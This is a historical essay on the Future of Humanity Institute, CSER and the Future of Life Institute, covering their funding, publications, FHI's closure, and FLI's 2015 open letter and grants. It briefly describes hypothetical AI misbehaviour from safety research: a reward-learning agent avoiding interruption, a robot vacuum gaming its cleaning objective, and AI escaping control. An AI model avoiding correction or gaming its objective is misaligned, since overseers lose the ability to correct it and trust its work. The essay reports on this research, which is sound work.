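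FHI's staff also saw scholarship partly as a way to persuade people. Sandberg writes that the institute favoured field-building and "a form of advocacy once important insights came about". The staff tried to reach the public, policymakers, entrepreneurs and particular research fields as well as other academics, but generally wanted the insights first.

### FHI's early papers

FHI, Bostrom's institute, began as a three-year project. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the IT entrepreneur and futurist James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of that gift paid for FHI.

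That share did not cover everything Bostrom and his colleagues wanted to study, and they had few private donors, so they also applied for ordinary academic grants. Their first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that they tried to produce the promised "deliverables" while protecting time for the questions they really cared about. They felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, which scholars in an established discipline would recognise as a familiar kind of work. The pressure also affected hiring, because Oxford faculty from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels and candidates needed work that those members could understand.

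Under these conditions, FHI produced five books and 43 articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007, as well as its 40 journal papers. Sandberg admits that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than FHI's purpose. He quotes a comment from the institute's side that FHI took on less relevant work because it lacked private money, and that private donors might then see that work as a reason not to give.

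The pressure also helped by pushing staff to turn vague worries into problems that other academics could check. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg did this in a 2010 paper about very unlikely disasters. Suppose physicists calculate that a new particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their theory or arithmetic is seriously wrong, and that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if so. This adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total probability. The true risk is about a thousand times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

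The three authors applied this reasoning to existing safety analyses of accelerators and found them somewhat flawed. A risk analyst can accept their argument without having any opinion about AI. The argument is a good reason to distrust confident assurances that a disaster is next to impossible, although it does not show that any particular disaster is likely.

Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, later a co-founder of FLI, had addressed a related problem in *Nature* in 2005. Nobody can observe a history in which humanity has died out, so a long record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. They showed how to correct for this effect and still put an upper limit on a category of unknown risks. Papers like these gave existential risk some methods of its own, which it needed for other academics to treat it as a field.

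FHI's staff did outreach from early on, so "research before fame" describes it only roughly. In November 2006 they helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about rationality from which LessWrong later grew. Peter Taylor, a research associate, founded a network to bring scientific advice on risk to insurers. FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks included AI as one of several topics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke there. But until 2014 FHI had no single work that many outsiders had read.

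### From a chapter to a bestseller

By 2010 FHI's staff had concluded that human enhancement would probably matter less over the coming years than AI and catastrophic risks. The AI chapter of Bostrom's book was by then becoming a separate project. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI and gave attendees an early manuscript. One of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the new AI company DeepMind.

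A study group at FHI discussed the book while Bostrom was writing it, and the discussions led to separate papers. In 2012 he published a journal article on the orthogonality thesis and convergent instrumental values, the two claims about AI systems' goals that MIRI also relied on. The same year he, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong published a study of "oracle" AI, a system restricted to answering questions. FHI had hired its technical researchers Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012, before the book appeared, so money attracted by the book's fame cannot have funded their appointments.

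FHI hosted two more conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building AI with general abilities and the other on its likely effects. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another conference, on the philosophy and theory of AI, in September 2013. Bostrom therefore had more than three years to hear objections from philosophers and computer scientists before he published. MIRI's 2013 theorem had reached expert readers within hours, and they could check it by following a proof, but Bostrom's argument needed longer examination because it depended on many uncertain judgements about technology and human behaviour.

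*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it, and Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had seen nothing better on the dangers of AI. Bostrom also spoke to a United Nations committee in October 2015. Ough partly credits Bostrom's gift for storytelling, which suggests that Oxford's name was not enough by itself. FHI had been at Oxford since 2005, and its earlier academic books had not been comparably successful.

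AI researchers were harder to persuade than technology investors. Some doubted that there was real science in AI safety. Sandberg writes that FHI's staff began to attend and publish at AI conferences partly in response, and partly because the work interested them. In 2015 Armstrong and three researchers from MIRI presented a paper on "corrigibility", an AI system's property of accepting correction from its makers. The next year he and Laurent Orseau presented one on "safely interruptible agents". An AI system that learns by collecting rewards may learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward, and Armstrong and Orseau looked for ways to prevent that. Conference referees could judge such work as computer science, regardless of their opinion of Bostrom's book.

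FHI also trained people who later had more influence elsewhere. Jan Leike, for example, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of an AI system's answers to guide its further training. Ough writes that every major language model now depends on this method. Leike did this work after his time at FHI, so it is hard to determine how much credit the institute deserves.

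Surveys were another way for FHI to make the subject respectable. In 2017, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when they expected machines to match human abilities and how well that might turn out. They generally expected human-level AI within a few decades and assigned a non-trivial probability to extremely bad outcomes, including extinction. Sandberg thinks there are good reasons to doubt such forecasts, but the survey still made it harder to claim that only philosophers were worried.

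Eric Drexler, one of FHI's own researchers, disagreed with the picture of AI behind much of this work. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that many tasks do not require a system with goals of its own, and that engineers and companies were more likely to build a collection of specialised AI services. Holden Karnofsky had made a similar case for "tool" AI to MIRI in 2012. FHI published Drexler's work as a technical report, which suggests that the institute wanted to do more than promote its director's book.

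### The money before and after the book

FHI's income rose sharply after 2014. The figures below come from Sandberg.

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
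| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| FLI | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The Martin School, Amlin and private donors together gave a little over £4 million over about ten years. Open Philanthropy's two grants came to £14.9 million, roughly three and a half times as much.

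The new money also left FHI freer to choose its subjects, because Open Philanthropy's grants were unrestricted. Amlin, by contrast, had wanted to know whether many insurers could fail together because they relied on the same few imperfect catastrophe models. FHI helped produce a system for scoring that risk in 2015, and Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit.

FHI's income had started to grow before *Superintelligence* was published, so the timing does not prove that the book brought in the later money. FHI secured the Martin School's second grant in 2011, and Amlin's support began in 2013. The European grant was for research on making decisions under great uncertainty, a subject FHI had worked on for years.

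Machine learning also improved in the 2010s in ways that surprised even specialists, which gave donors a reason to worry about AI whether or not they had read Bostrom. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had written in 2010 that AI's risks deserved serious discussion. By the time of the £13.3 million grant, FHI also had conference papers and a governance programme that a funder could judge.

Musk is the best evidence that the book directly attracted donations, since he praised it and soon became a donor to FHI. But he might have given for other reasons, and the book might have suited an interest he already had. The book probably helped FHI raise money, if only by making the institute easy to find, but it would take the donors' own records or testimony to establish how much of the £14.9 million would have come without it.

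### CSER's announcement

CSER began with a chance meeting between Price and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn told Price that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price was intrigued to hear this from a founder of Skype, and introduced him to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, who had worried about such dangers for years. In his 2003 book, Rees had put the chance of civilisation ending this century as high as 50:50, according to Whitehead in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*.

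At the launch, Price compared humanity's possible future with the position of gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment and shape it to suit themselves, without any hostility towards them. He and Tallinn stressed that their projections were uncertain, and argued that this uncertainty was a reason to study the danger. Their argument made it easier to defend seeking fame before doing research. The founders could not yet have supported a detailed claim about how or when AI might cause a catastrophe, but they could honestly say that very few people were studying the danger.

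They and their advisers lent their reputations to a question. The Kurzweil Library lists eight advisers in June 2012, among them Bostrom, Tegmark, the philosopher David Chalmers, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the geneticist George Church. By early 2014, Whitehead counted 26 scientists, including Stephen Hawking. Judging by their listed posts, none of the first eight was a computer scientist. Eminent astronomers and geneticists could reasonably judge whether a possible disaster deserved study, but AI researchers had little reason to accept their views on how AI systems would behave.

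CSER's founders spent most of the nine months after its launch turning the announcement into an organisation. Price approached FHI about raising money together, and in January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council to fund a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Bostrom, Price, Rees and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead it. The proposal passed the first two rounds of selection, and the founders expected a final decision at the end of the year. Meanwhile, an interdisciplinary research centre at Cambridge agreed to host CSER, and Tallinn gave money for lectures, workshops, outreach and more grant applications.

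CSER's acting manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was an administrator at FHI, and Tallinn's gift paid for part of his time. People who had read about the launch were asking what had happened since. The three founders gave the first public lecture on 26 February 2014, according to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* (2014). If the European bid had succeeded, CSER would have expected to hire a full team that spring, but its research programme had still not begun in early 2015.

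So the research came more than two years after the publicity. In that time CSER gained advisers, a host, seed money and a strong joint application, all of which would have been harder for an unknown group to get. But it had few results of its own to show people the headlines had interested. FHI, by contrast, had plenty of papers but a small audience for most of its first decade.

CSER relied on FHI from the start, which makes the two histories hard to compare. It shared FHI's administrator, took Bostrom as an adviser and wrote its first large grant application with FHI. Its founders could seek attention before doing the research partly because FHI had already spent seven years on it. A group without that earlier work to draw on would have taken a bigger risk.

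### Writing for governments

Both centres came to write for governments as well as academics. FHI did so partly because finding a way to make advanced AI safe might not be enough. Companies and governments would still have to use it, and competition might tempt them to skip it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this competition and showed that competitors may choose speed over caution when the winner takes everything.

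Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which grew into FHI's largest team. In 2018 he published a research agenda that gave other scholars questions to work on. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities challenged several common beliefs about competition with the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a way to spread the benefits of advanced AI beyond the companies that build it.

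*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and many others, is the clearest example of research meant for policymakers. It came out of a workshop FHI organised the year before. Avin worked at CSER, and his co-authors included Dario Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's technical assumptions a few years earlier. They examined how people might use AI for cyberattacks, physical attacks and political manipulation, and recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to prevent this.

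The report was about people using AI maliciously, although Sandberg notes that FHI was mainly concerned with AI systems that could cause harm without any human malice. Governments already have police forces, armies and computer-security agencies to deal with malicious people, so an official could use the report without first accepting that a machine might escape human control. That made it easier to get officials to listen, but it also meant that an official could agree with all of it and still have no opinion about extinction, much as a logician could enjoy MIRI's theorem without worrying about AI.

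The report mainly calls for closer cooperation and further study, so it is best classed as strategy research with some field-building. It would count as policy advocacy if it had been part of a campaign for a particular law. Sandberg calls it influential but doesn't name a decision that it changed.

There is better evidence that officials noticed some of FHI's other work. At least eight of its researchers gave presentations to the UK parliament. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) in a speech to the UN General Assembly. The same year, people from FHI and CSER helped write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and a government minister mentioned it favourably. A quotation in a speech does not show that policy changed, and Sandberg acknowledges that the Covid-19 pandemic had made decision-makers much more interested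 in global risks.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) moved in the same direction. By 2020 its stated goals were to understand existential risk, develop strategies to reduce it, and build a community of academics, technologists and policymakers. It also gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, where Avin, Sundaram and colleagues began with the committee's question about what "extreme risk" means. In 2012 CSER's founders had to argue that such questions belonged in serious discussion, so it is a sign of progress that a parliamentary committee asked one, whether or not CSER deserves the credit.

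### CSER in 2026

CSER is still open, though AI is now only one part of its work. Its director, S. M. Amadae, is a political scientist who joined in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She studies nuclear war, climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes a free online textbook and course that the centre launched in May 2026.

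CSER has also taken on the ordinary duties of a university department. It runs a master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience, and in 2026 the University of Cambridge advertised for an assistant professor to teach, examine and help with admissions as well as do research. CSER continues to work with government through Evidence Exchange (EvEx), a publicly funded programme that gives civil servants new ways to learn from researchers. The university advertised a post on the programme in *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026).

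A centre with students and several subjects is more useful to its university and depends less on public interest in any one danger. But much of the centre's effort goes to work other than AI, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks AI is by far the most urgent risk. The founders intended this breadth from the start, since their 2012 statement covered biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change as well as AI.

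### What Oxford asked in return

FHI kept its distance from normal university life. Bostrom did not require his staff to teach, and he tried to protect them from administrative work so that they could think. This helped the research, but FHI still needed Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy to approve its appointments and handle its money.

That became harder as FHI grew. At its peak it had around 40 staff, more than the faculty itself, according to Ough, and non-philosophers far outnumbered philosophers. Sandberg writes that the institute found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. A small grant once took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was the largest in the faculty's history, but much of it remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to hire and later stopped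 hiring.

In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. It negotiated some exceptions, but FHI could no longer replace most of the people who left. In 2021 the governance team left the university to escape the restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

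The restrictions also kept FHI from doing some work. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project there that reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials from several governments. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. University rules would have made it too difficult to accept the money and hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

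### Why the institute closed

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and every former member of staff whom Ough interviewed believed that the university had meant to throttle FHI's work. Oxford said publicly that it regularly reviews how it organises research, that it had decided to close FHI after such a review, and that it recognised the institute's important contribution. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI. The chair of the faculty declined to comment when Ough asked him for an interview.

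The faculty has not explained the freeze publicly, so the belief that it was hostile remains unproven. Most of the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side. *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's history, discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder.

Some of that testimony is critical of FHI, which makes it more credible. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that during his years there the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of the offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. In his resignation letter of August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He thought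 Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg accepts much of this. He writes that FHI invested too little in university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford.

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, had a simpler explanation: the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In its early years FHI had needed to produce recognisably academic papers to get money. Once outside donors removed that need, it had less reason to do work the faculty respected. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to think much of the institute.

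Critics outside Oxford had more serious objections. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996. He had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to describe how others would take the remark. Émile P. Torres, who had found the email, was a former supporter of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is the key moral priority of our time. Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism was motivated by eugenics. Bostrom said he completely repudiated the email. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August 2023 told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

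Bostrom says the university told him that the affair had nothing to do with the closure. The affair cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years earlier, but it damaged FHI's reputation and kept Bostrom away for months while his colleagues were trying to save the institute. They discussed appointing a chief executive, moving to the physics faculty and leaving Oxford altogether. None of these plans worked out, in part because staff were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford.

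Other groups managed their relationship with Oxford better or needed it less. The Global Priorities Institute also studied large questions about the future, but its work looked more like conventional philosophy, and it was still open in the same Oxford faculty when Ough wrote. The Centre for the Governance of AI kept its subject and much of its network when it left Oxford, and Sandberg says it has been a great success since. By 2021 AI governance already had a research agenda and an audience, so Dafoe's team could do without Oxford's name more easily than Bostrom could have in 2005.

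## Winning over AI researchers: FLI's conferences, letters and grants

CSER had launched with famous supporters from outside computer science, who had little authority with AI researchers. FLI's founders set out to win over the researchers themselves, starting with a private conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Less than two weeks after the conference opened, FLI had a research agenda, an open letter supporting it and a promise of $10 million for the research.

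### The meeting in Puerto Rico

About 80 people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven scientific organisers, nine of whom worked in AI. They included Stuart Russell; Peter Norvig of Google, Russell's co-author on the field's standard textbook; and all three founders of DeepMind. Max Tegmark was the only FLI founder among the eleven. Invitees could see that leading people in the field thought the meeting worth their time. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015), Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both FLI and CSER, paid for the meeting. CSER helped to organise it.

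FLI kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. People from AI companies could therefore talk about the dangers of AI without being quoted in the press.

Extinction took up only part of the programme. The four themes were the economy, law and ethics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would rapidly improve themselves. Nick Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke on the intelligence explosion, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI sat on the panel. The organisers also set aside more than two hours on each of two afternoons for discussion on the beach.

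Conn (2015) wrote in FLI's end-of-year newsletter, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" had signed the letter by the end. FLI hosted the conference, so this is its own account, and some of the guests needed no persuading because they worked at MIRI, FHI or CSER. But most of the organisers and speakers with no connection to those groups signed too.

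### The research agenda

According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the first drafts of both the letter and the longer agenda attached to it. János Krámar and Richard Mallah, who worked with FLI, contributed heavily to the agenda, and many people from the conference commented on it. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), separates short-term priorities from long-term ones. The short-term part covers jobs and inequality, the legal liability of driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and four problems in computer science.

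The first is verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a perfect proof can still do harm if φ is false or if ψ is not what people wanted. The second problem, validity, is making sure that ψ is the right requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, its best plan is to keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. The third problem, security, is keeping intruders from manipulating a system, and the fourth, control, is keeping people able to correct it once it is running.

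The long-term part covers the same four problems for systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself, because of the limits on formal proof that MIRI had been studying as the Löbian obstacle. Validity becomes harder because nobody can write down everything that people value. One possible answer is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want by watching what they do. Security would include building "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave. For control, the agenda proposes more work on corrigibility, which researchers at MIRI and FHI had begun to study.

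Several of these problems came from MIRI's papers, and the three authors name MIRI as a group whose approaches others might "extend or critique". When MIRI gave up most of its outreach, it relied on other organisations to introduce such problems to AI researchers. The problems now reached those researchers in a document whose first author had co-written their field's textbook.

Russell and colleagues wrote that researchers disagreed widely about the chance of achieving human-level AI, but that few would confidently call it negligible. The physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Without claiming that human-level AI was close, or even likely, Russell and colleagues argued that the chance need not be high to justify a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring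 a house.

The Rutherford story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often that happens. The insurance comparison is sound, but it justifies only a modest expense. Someone could accept it fully and still think that slowing AI development would mean giving up far too much.

The agenda also acknowledges sceptics, quoting an earlier panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, which had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still favoured more research. The agenda "vigorously contest[s]" the label "anti-AI", which some people had applied to its proposals.

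### What the letter contained

FLI announced the letter on 11 January, according to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), has the same title as the agenda but is only a few paragraphs long. It describes AI's progress, mentions the possible end of disease and poverty, and recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Its most direct statement of the problem is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

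The letter does not use the words "risk", "danger", "safety" or "extinction". The nearest equivalent is "potential pitfalls". It also makes no prediction about human-level AI, proposes no law and does not suggest that anyone should slow down. Superintelligence is discussed only in the second part of the attachment.

Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by the day of the announcement, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). A week later the number had passed 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when AAAI's magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter, and FLI's counter has since reached 11,251.

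These totals are less informative than they look, because anyone could sign. The magazine's editor noted that the signatories included filmmakers, health-care professionals and artists. The well-known names are better evidence. The leading deep-learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun signed, as did the founders of DeepMind, research leaders at Microsoft and IBM, the president of AAAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

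### Why so many researchers could sign

The signatories asked for research and did not ask anyone to stop their work. The head of an AI laboratory could therefore sign the letter and keep trying to make AI more capable without contradicting it. A request for restraint would have forced that person to choose between signing and continuing that work.

The proposal also fitted how researchers saw themselves, because it treated safety work as an expansion of their own field, which had so far concentrated on making AI effective. Many also stood to gain if the idea caught on, since more AI research would mean more money for them. Russell, AAAI's president Tom Dietterich, Francesca Rossi and Moshe Vardi all signed and later won grants from FLI. This is a reason to treat their support differently from support for something that would have cost them money, though it does not make them insincere.

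Signing the letter required little, so a signature was weak evidence of how strongly the signatory felt. The letter showed that famous researchers were no longer too embarrassed to be associated with the subject, but not that they would give anything up for it.

### Did the signatories agree?

The reactions to the letter in January 2015 suggest that its signatories were agreeing to different things. The Future of Humanity Institute was pleased that research it had pushed for through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was gaining acceptance among AI researchers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, welcomed the letter because the agenda included questions about such weapons. The letter also inspired some economists and business leaders to produce a separate letter on AI and the economy, with specific policy suggestions.

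Musk summarised the letter as "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", although the letter did not use those words. His summary fairly described the agenda's purpose, but a signatory who was thinking mainly of driverless cars might have been surprised to learn that they had endorsed a programme that also covered superintelligence.

Later events strengthen the objection. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the same text in 2015, but Hinton and Bengio later warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun dismissed the idea. They could sign the text without discovering this disagreement.

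But the objection is less damaging to the letter's actual purpose, because people who worry about different things can reasonably want the same research. A method for detecting when a learning system has met a situation its training did not prepare it for would help with driverless cars now, and might help with much more capable systems later. FLI only needed people to agree that such work was worth doing, and they did.

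It is misleading to cite the letter as evidence that thousands of experts feared a catastrophe. The letter did not cover what developers should do if the research was not finished in time. FLI directly addressed restraint in its 2023 letter, which asked for a pause.

### The gift and the call for proposals

Musk announced at the end of the conference that he would give $10 million, and FLI made the donation public on 15 January. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reprinted Musk's explanation that leading researchers thought AI safety was important and he agreed with them. FLI later said seeing this widespread agreement had moved him to give.

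That can only be part of the explanation. Musk was already an adviser to CSER, had praised *Superintelligence* and spoke in Puerto Rico, so his concern did not come from the letter. More plausibly, the conference gave him something respectable to fund. He could point to researchers who wanted the work done, an agenda that described it and an organisation ready to distribute the money.

FLI then invited proposals from computer science, law, economics, ethics, policy and education, but the Communications of the ACM reported that FLI would not pay for work with "the standard goal of making AI more capable". FLI planned to spend $6 million in this round, with most project grants between $100,000 and $500,000. Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July 2015 FLI chose 37 of them to share about $7 million and kept about $4 million for whatever areas later looked most promising (Kumar, 2015, *New International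 Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

### Open Philanthropy's share

The extra $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, whose staff had followed the competition from the start. Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of the foundation's technical advisers, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals without funding.

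The foundation believed that this was the first set of grants explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into the subject. Besides wanting the additional research, it worried that good applicants who got nothing would be put off for years. Applying takes weeks, and a researcher who had tried a strange new topic and failed might go back to an ordinary one.

There was also a technical reason. FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A $200,000 grant to a one-year project, for example, would use up part of the first year's allowance and leave money in the second and third years with no current project to spend it on. Open Philanthropy's grant did not have this restriction, so it could pay for the shorter projects. Lempel also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

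Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the research might turn out to be useless and that attention to the subject might provoke bad regulation, although it thought its grant would on balance make bad regulation less likely. It also found that FLI's two roles conflicted, since FLI had reason to point out weak proposals as a partner but to praise them when asking for money. FLI's estimate had suggested many more very strong proposals in the first round than Open Philanthropy's staff found when they read them.

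Some strong proposals from leading institutions were also missing from the second round. FLI had advised finalists, at expert reviewers' suggestion, that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought that small budgets and long application forms might have deterred some applicants, and might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. This gap looks more serious now than in 2015, given deep learning's later success.

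### Where the money went

CSER had reported in January that most of Musk's gift would go to technical research, but the largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a strategic research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also lists four grants for conferences and education, totalling about $449,000. Together, the five awards make up just under $2 million of the $7 million.

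The remaining $5 million or so paid for the ordinary project grants. Most of these were technical, but some went to law, economics and strategy, including $136,000 for Heather Roff's study of human control over AI weapons. The new centre was also meant to do some technical work, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). FLI therefore probably spent most of the money on technical research, as planned, though by a smaller margin than the phrase "AI safety research" might suggest.

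The technical projects varied widely. Dietterich studied "unknown unknowns", features of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated. Under his plan, a system would detect when it might be facing such features, rule out unsafe actions, and only then choose the best of the remaining ones.

Owain Evans worked on a flaw in methods that learn people's preferences from their choices, which is that they usually assume people choose perfectly. If someone put off going to the doctor for a year, such a method would infer that they did not much care about their health. Evans wanted algorithms that could allow for procrastination and impulse. Paul Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's first theorem, proposed a system that would act as its human operator would want if consulted, without having to consult the operator each time.

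Outside computer science, Seth Baum planned to model the steps by which people might build superintelligence, and to estimate how much measures such as government safety rules would help. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm its makers could not have predicted. The range of projects reflects the breadth of the letter that led to them.

### What the grants produced

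The best evidence is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), published about a year and a half into the projects. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Both figures measure activity, and the workshop count is generous because it includes workshops that grantees only attended.

Open Philanthropy's judgements of the projects are more useful:

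| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for building the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Might have merited its own funding; unlikely to have happened without these grants |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Unlikely to have merited its own funding; some might have happened anyway |
| People and groups in the effective altruism movement | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
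| Rationality training (CFAR and its summer programme) | 2 | Likely to be valuable; it later funded both itself |

The groups cover 29 of the 37 projects if they do not overlap. On this view, about a third of the grants clearly added something to the field, and at least as many went to work that the foundation found unconvincing or that might have happened without FLI. That is a respectable result for a small volunteer organisation running its first competition on an unfamiliar subject.

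The assessment was not fully independent, because it reports the views of two people, one of whom, Dewey, had helped to write the research agenda and run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. The foundation also had little confidence in its ratings, since it had not studied the projects in depth. It based the poor marks for policy and strategy in particular on what it called a brief review.

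Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that applicants would describe their existing work as safety research without changing it. FLI had made this easy by defining the subject broadly, which had won it wide support but also let many researchers claim to be working on safety already.

The clearest sign of wider influence came from the letter rather than the grants. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of basic research, contacted Russell partly because of it. Russell then argued for language similar to FLI's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. FLI wanted results like this because government agencies can pay for research for much longer than a single donor can. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link with a US military programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, but had no specific evidence for one.

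In June 2021 FLI returned to grant-making on a larger scale, announcing a $25 million programme for reducing existential risk. The next year it was paying for research fellowships. FLI's *July 2022 Newsletter* (2022) names its first postdoctoral fellow as Nisan Stiennon, who was studying agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, at Berkeley.

### From research to policy

FLI moved into policy before the grants had produced results. In July 2015, the month it chose the winning teams, it published a letter calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, presented it at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. By the end of the year, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed, along with over 17,000 other people. The signatories included LeCun, Norvig, Horvitz and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, all of whom had signed the January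 letter.

This letter asked for much more than the first, but many signatories could support it without giving anything up, since few of them made weapons. Governments would have to accept the restraint, and their armed forces had reasons to refuse.

Autonomous weapons were already on the international agenda before FLI's letter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in early 2013, and later that year the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to discuss the issue. FLI's letter gave diplomats a long list of experts who wanted a ban. FLI organised a second letter in 2017, when the talks moved to a more formal group of government experts. Governments have still not agreed to a ban.

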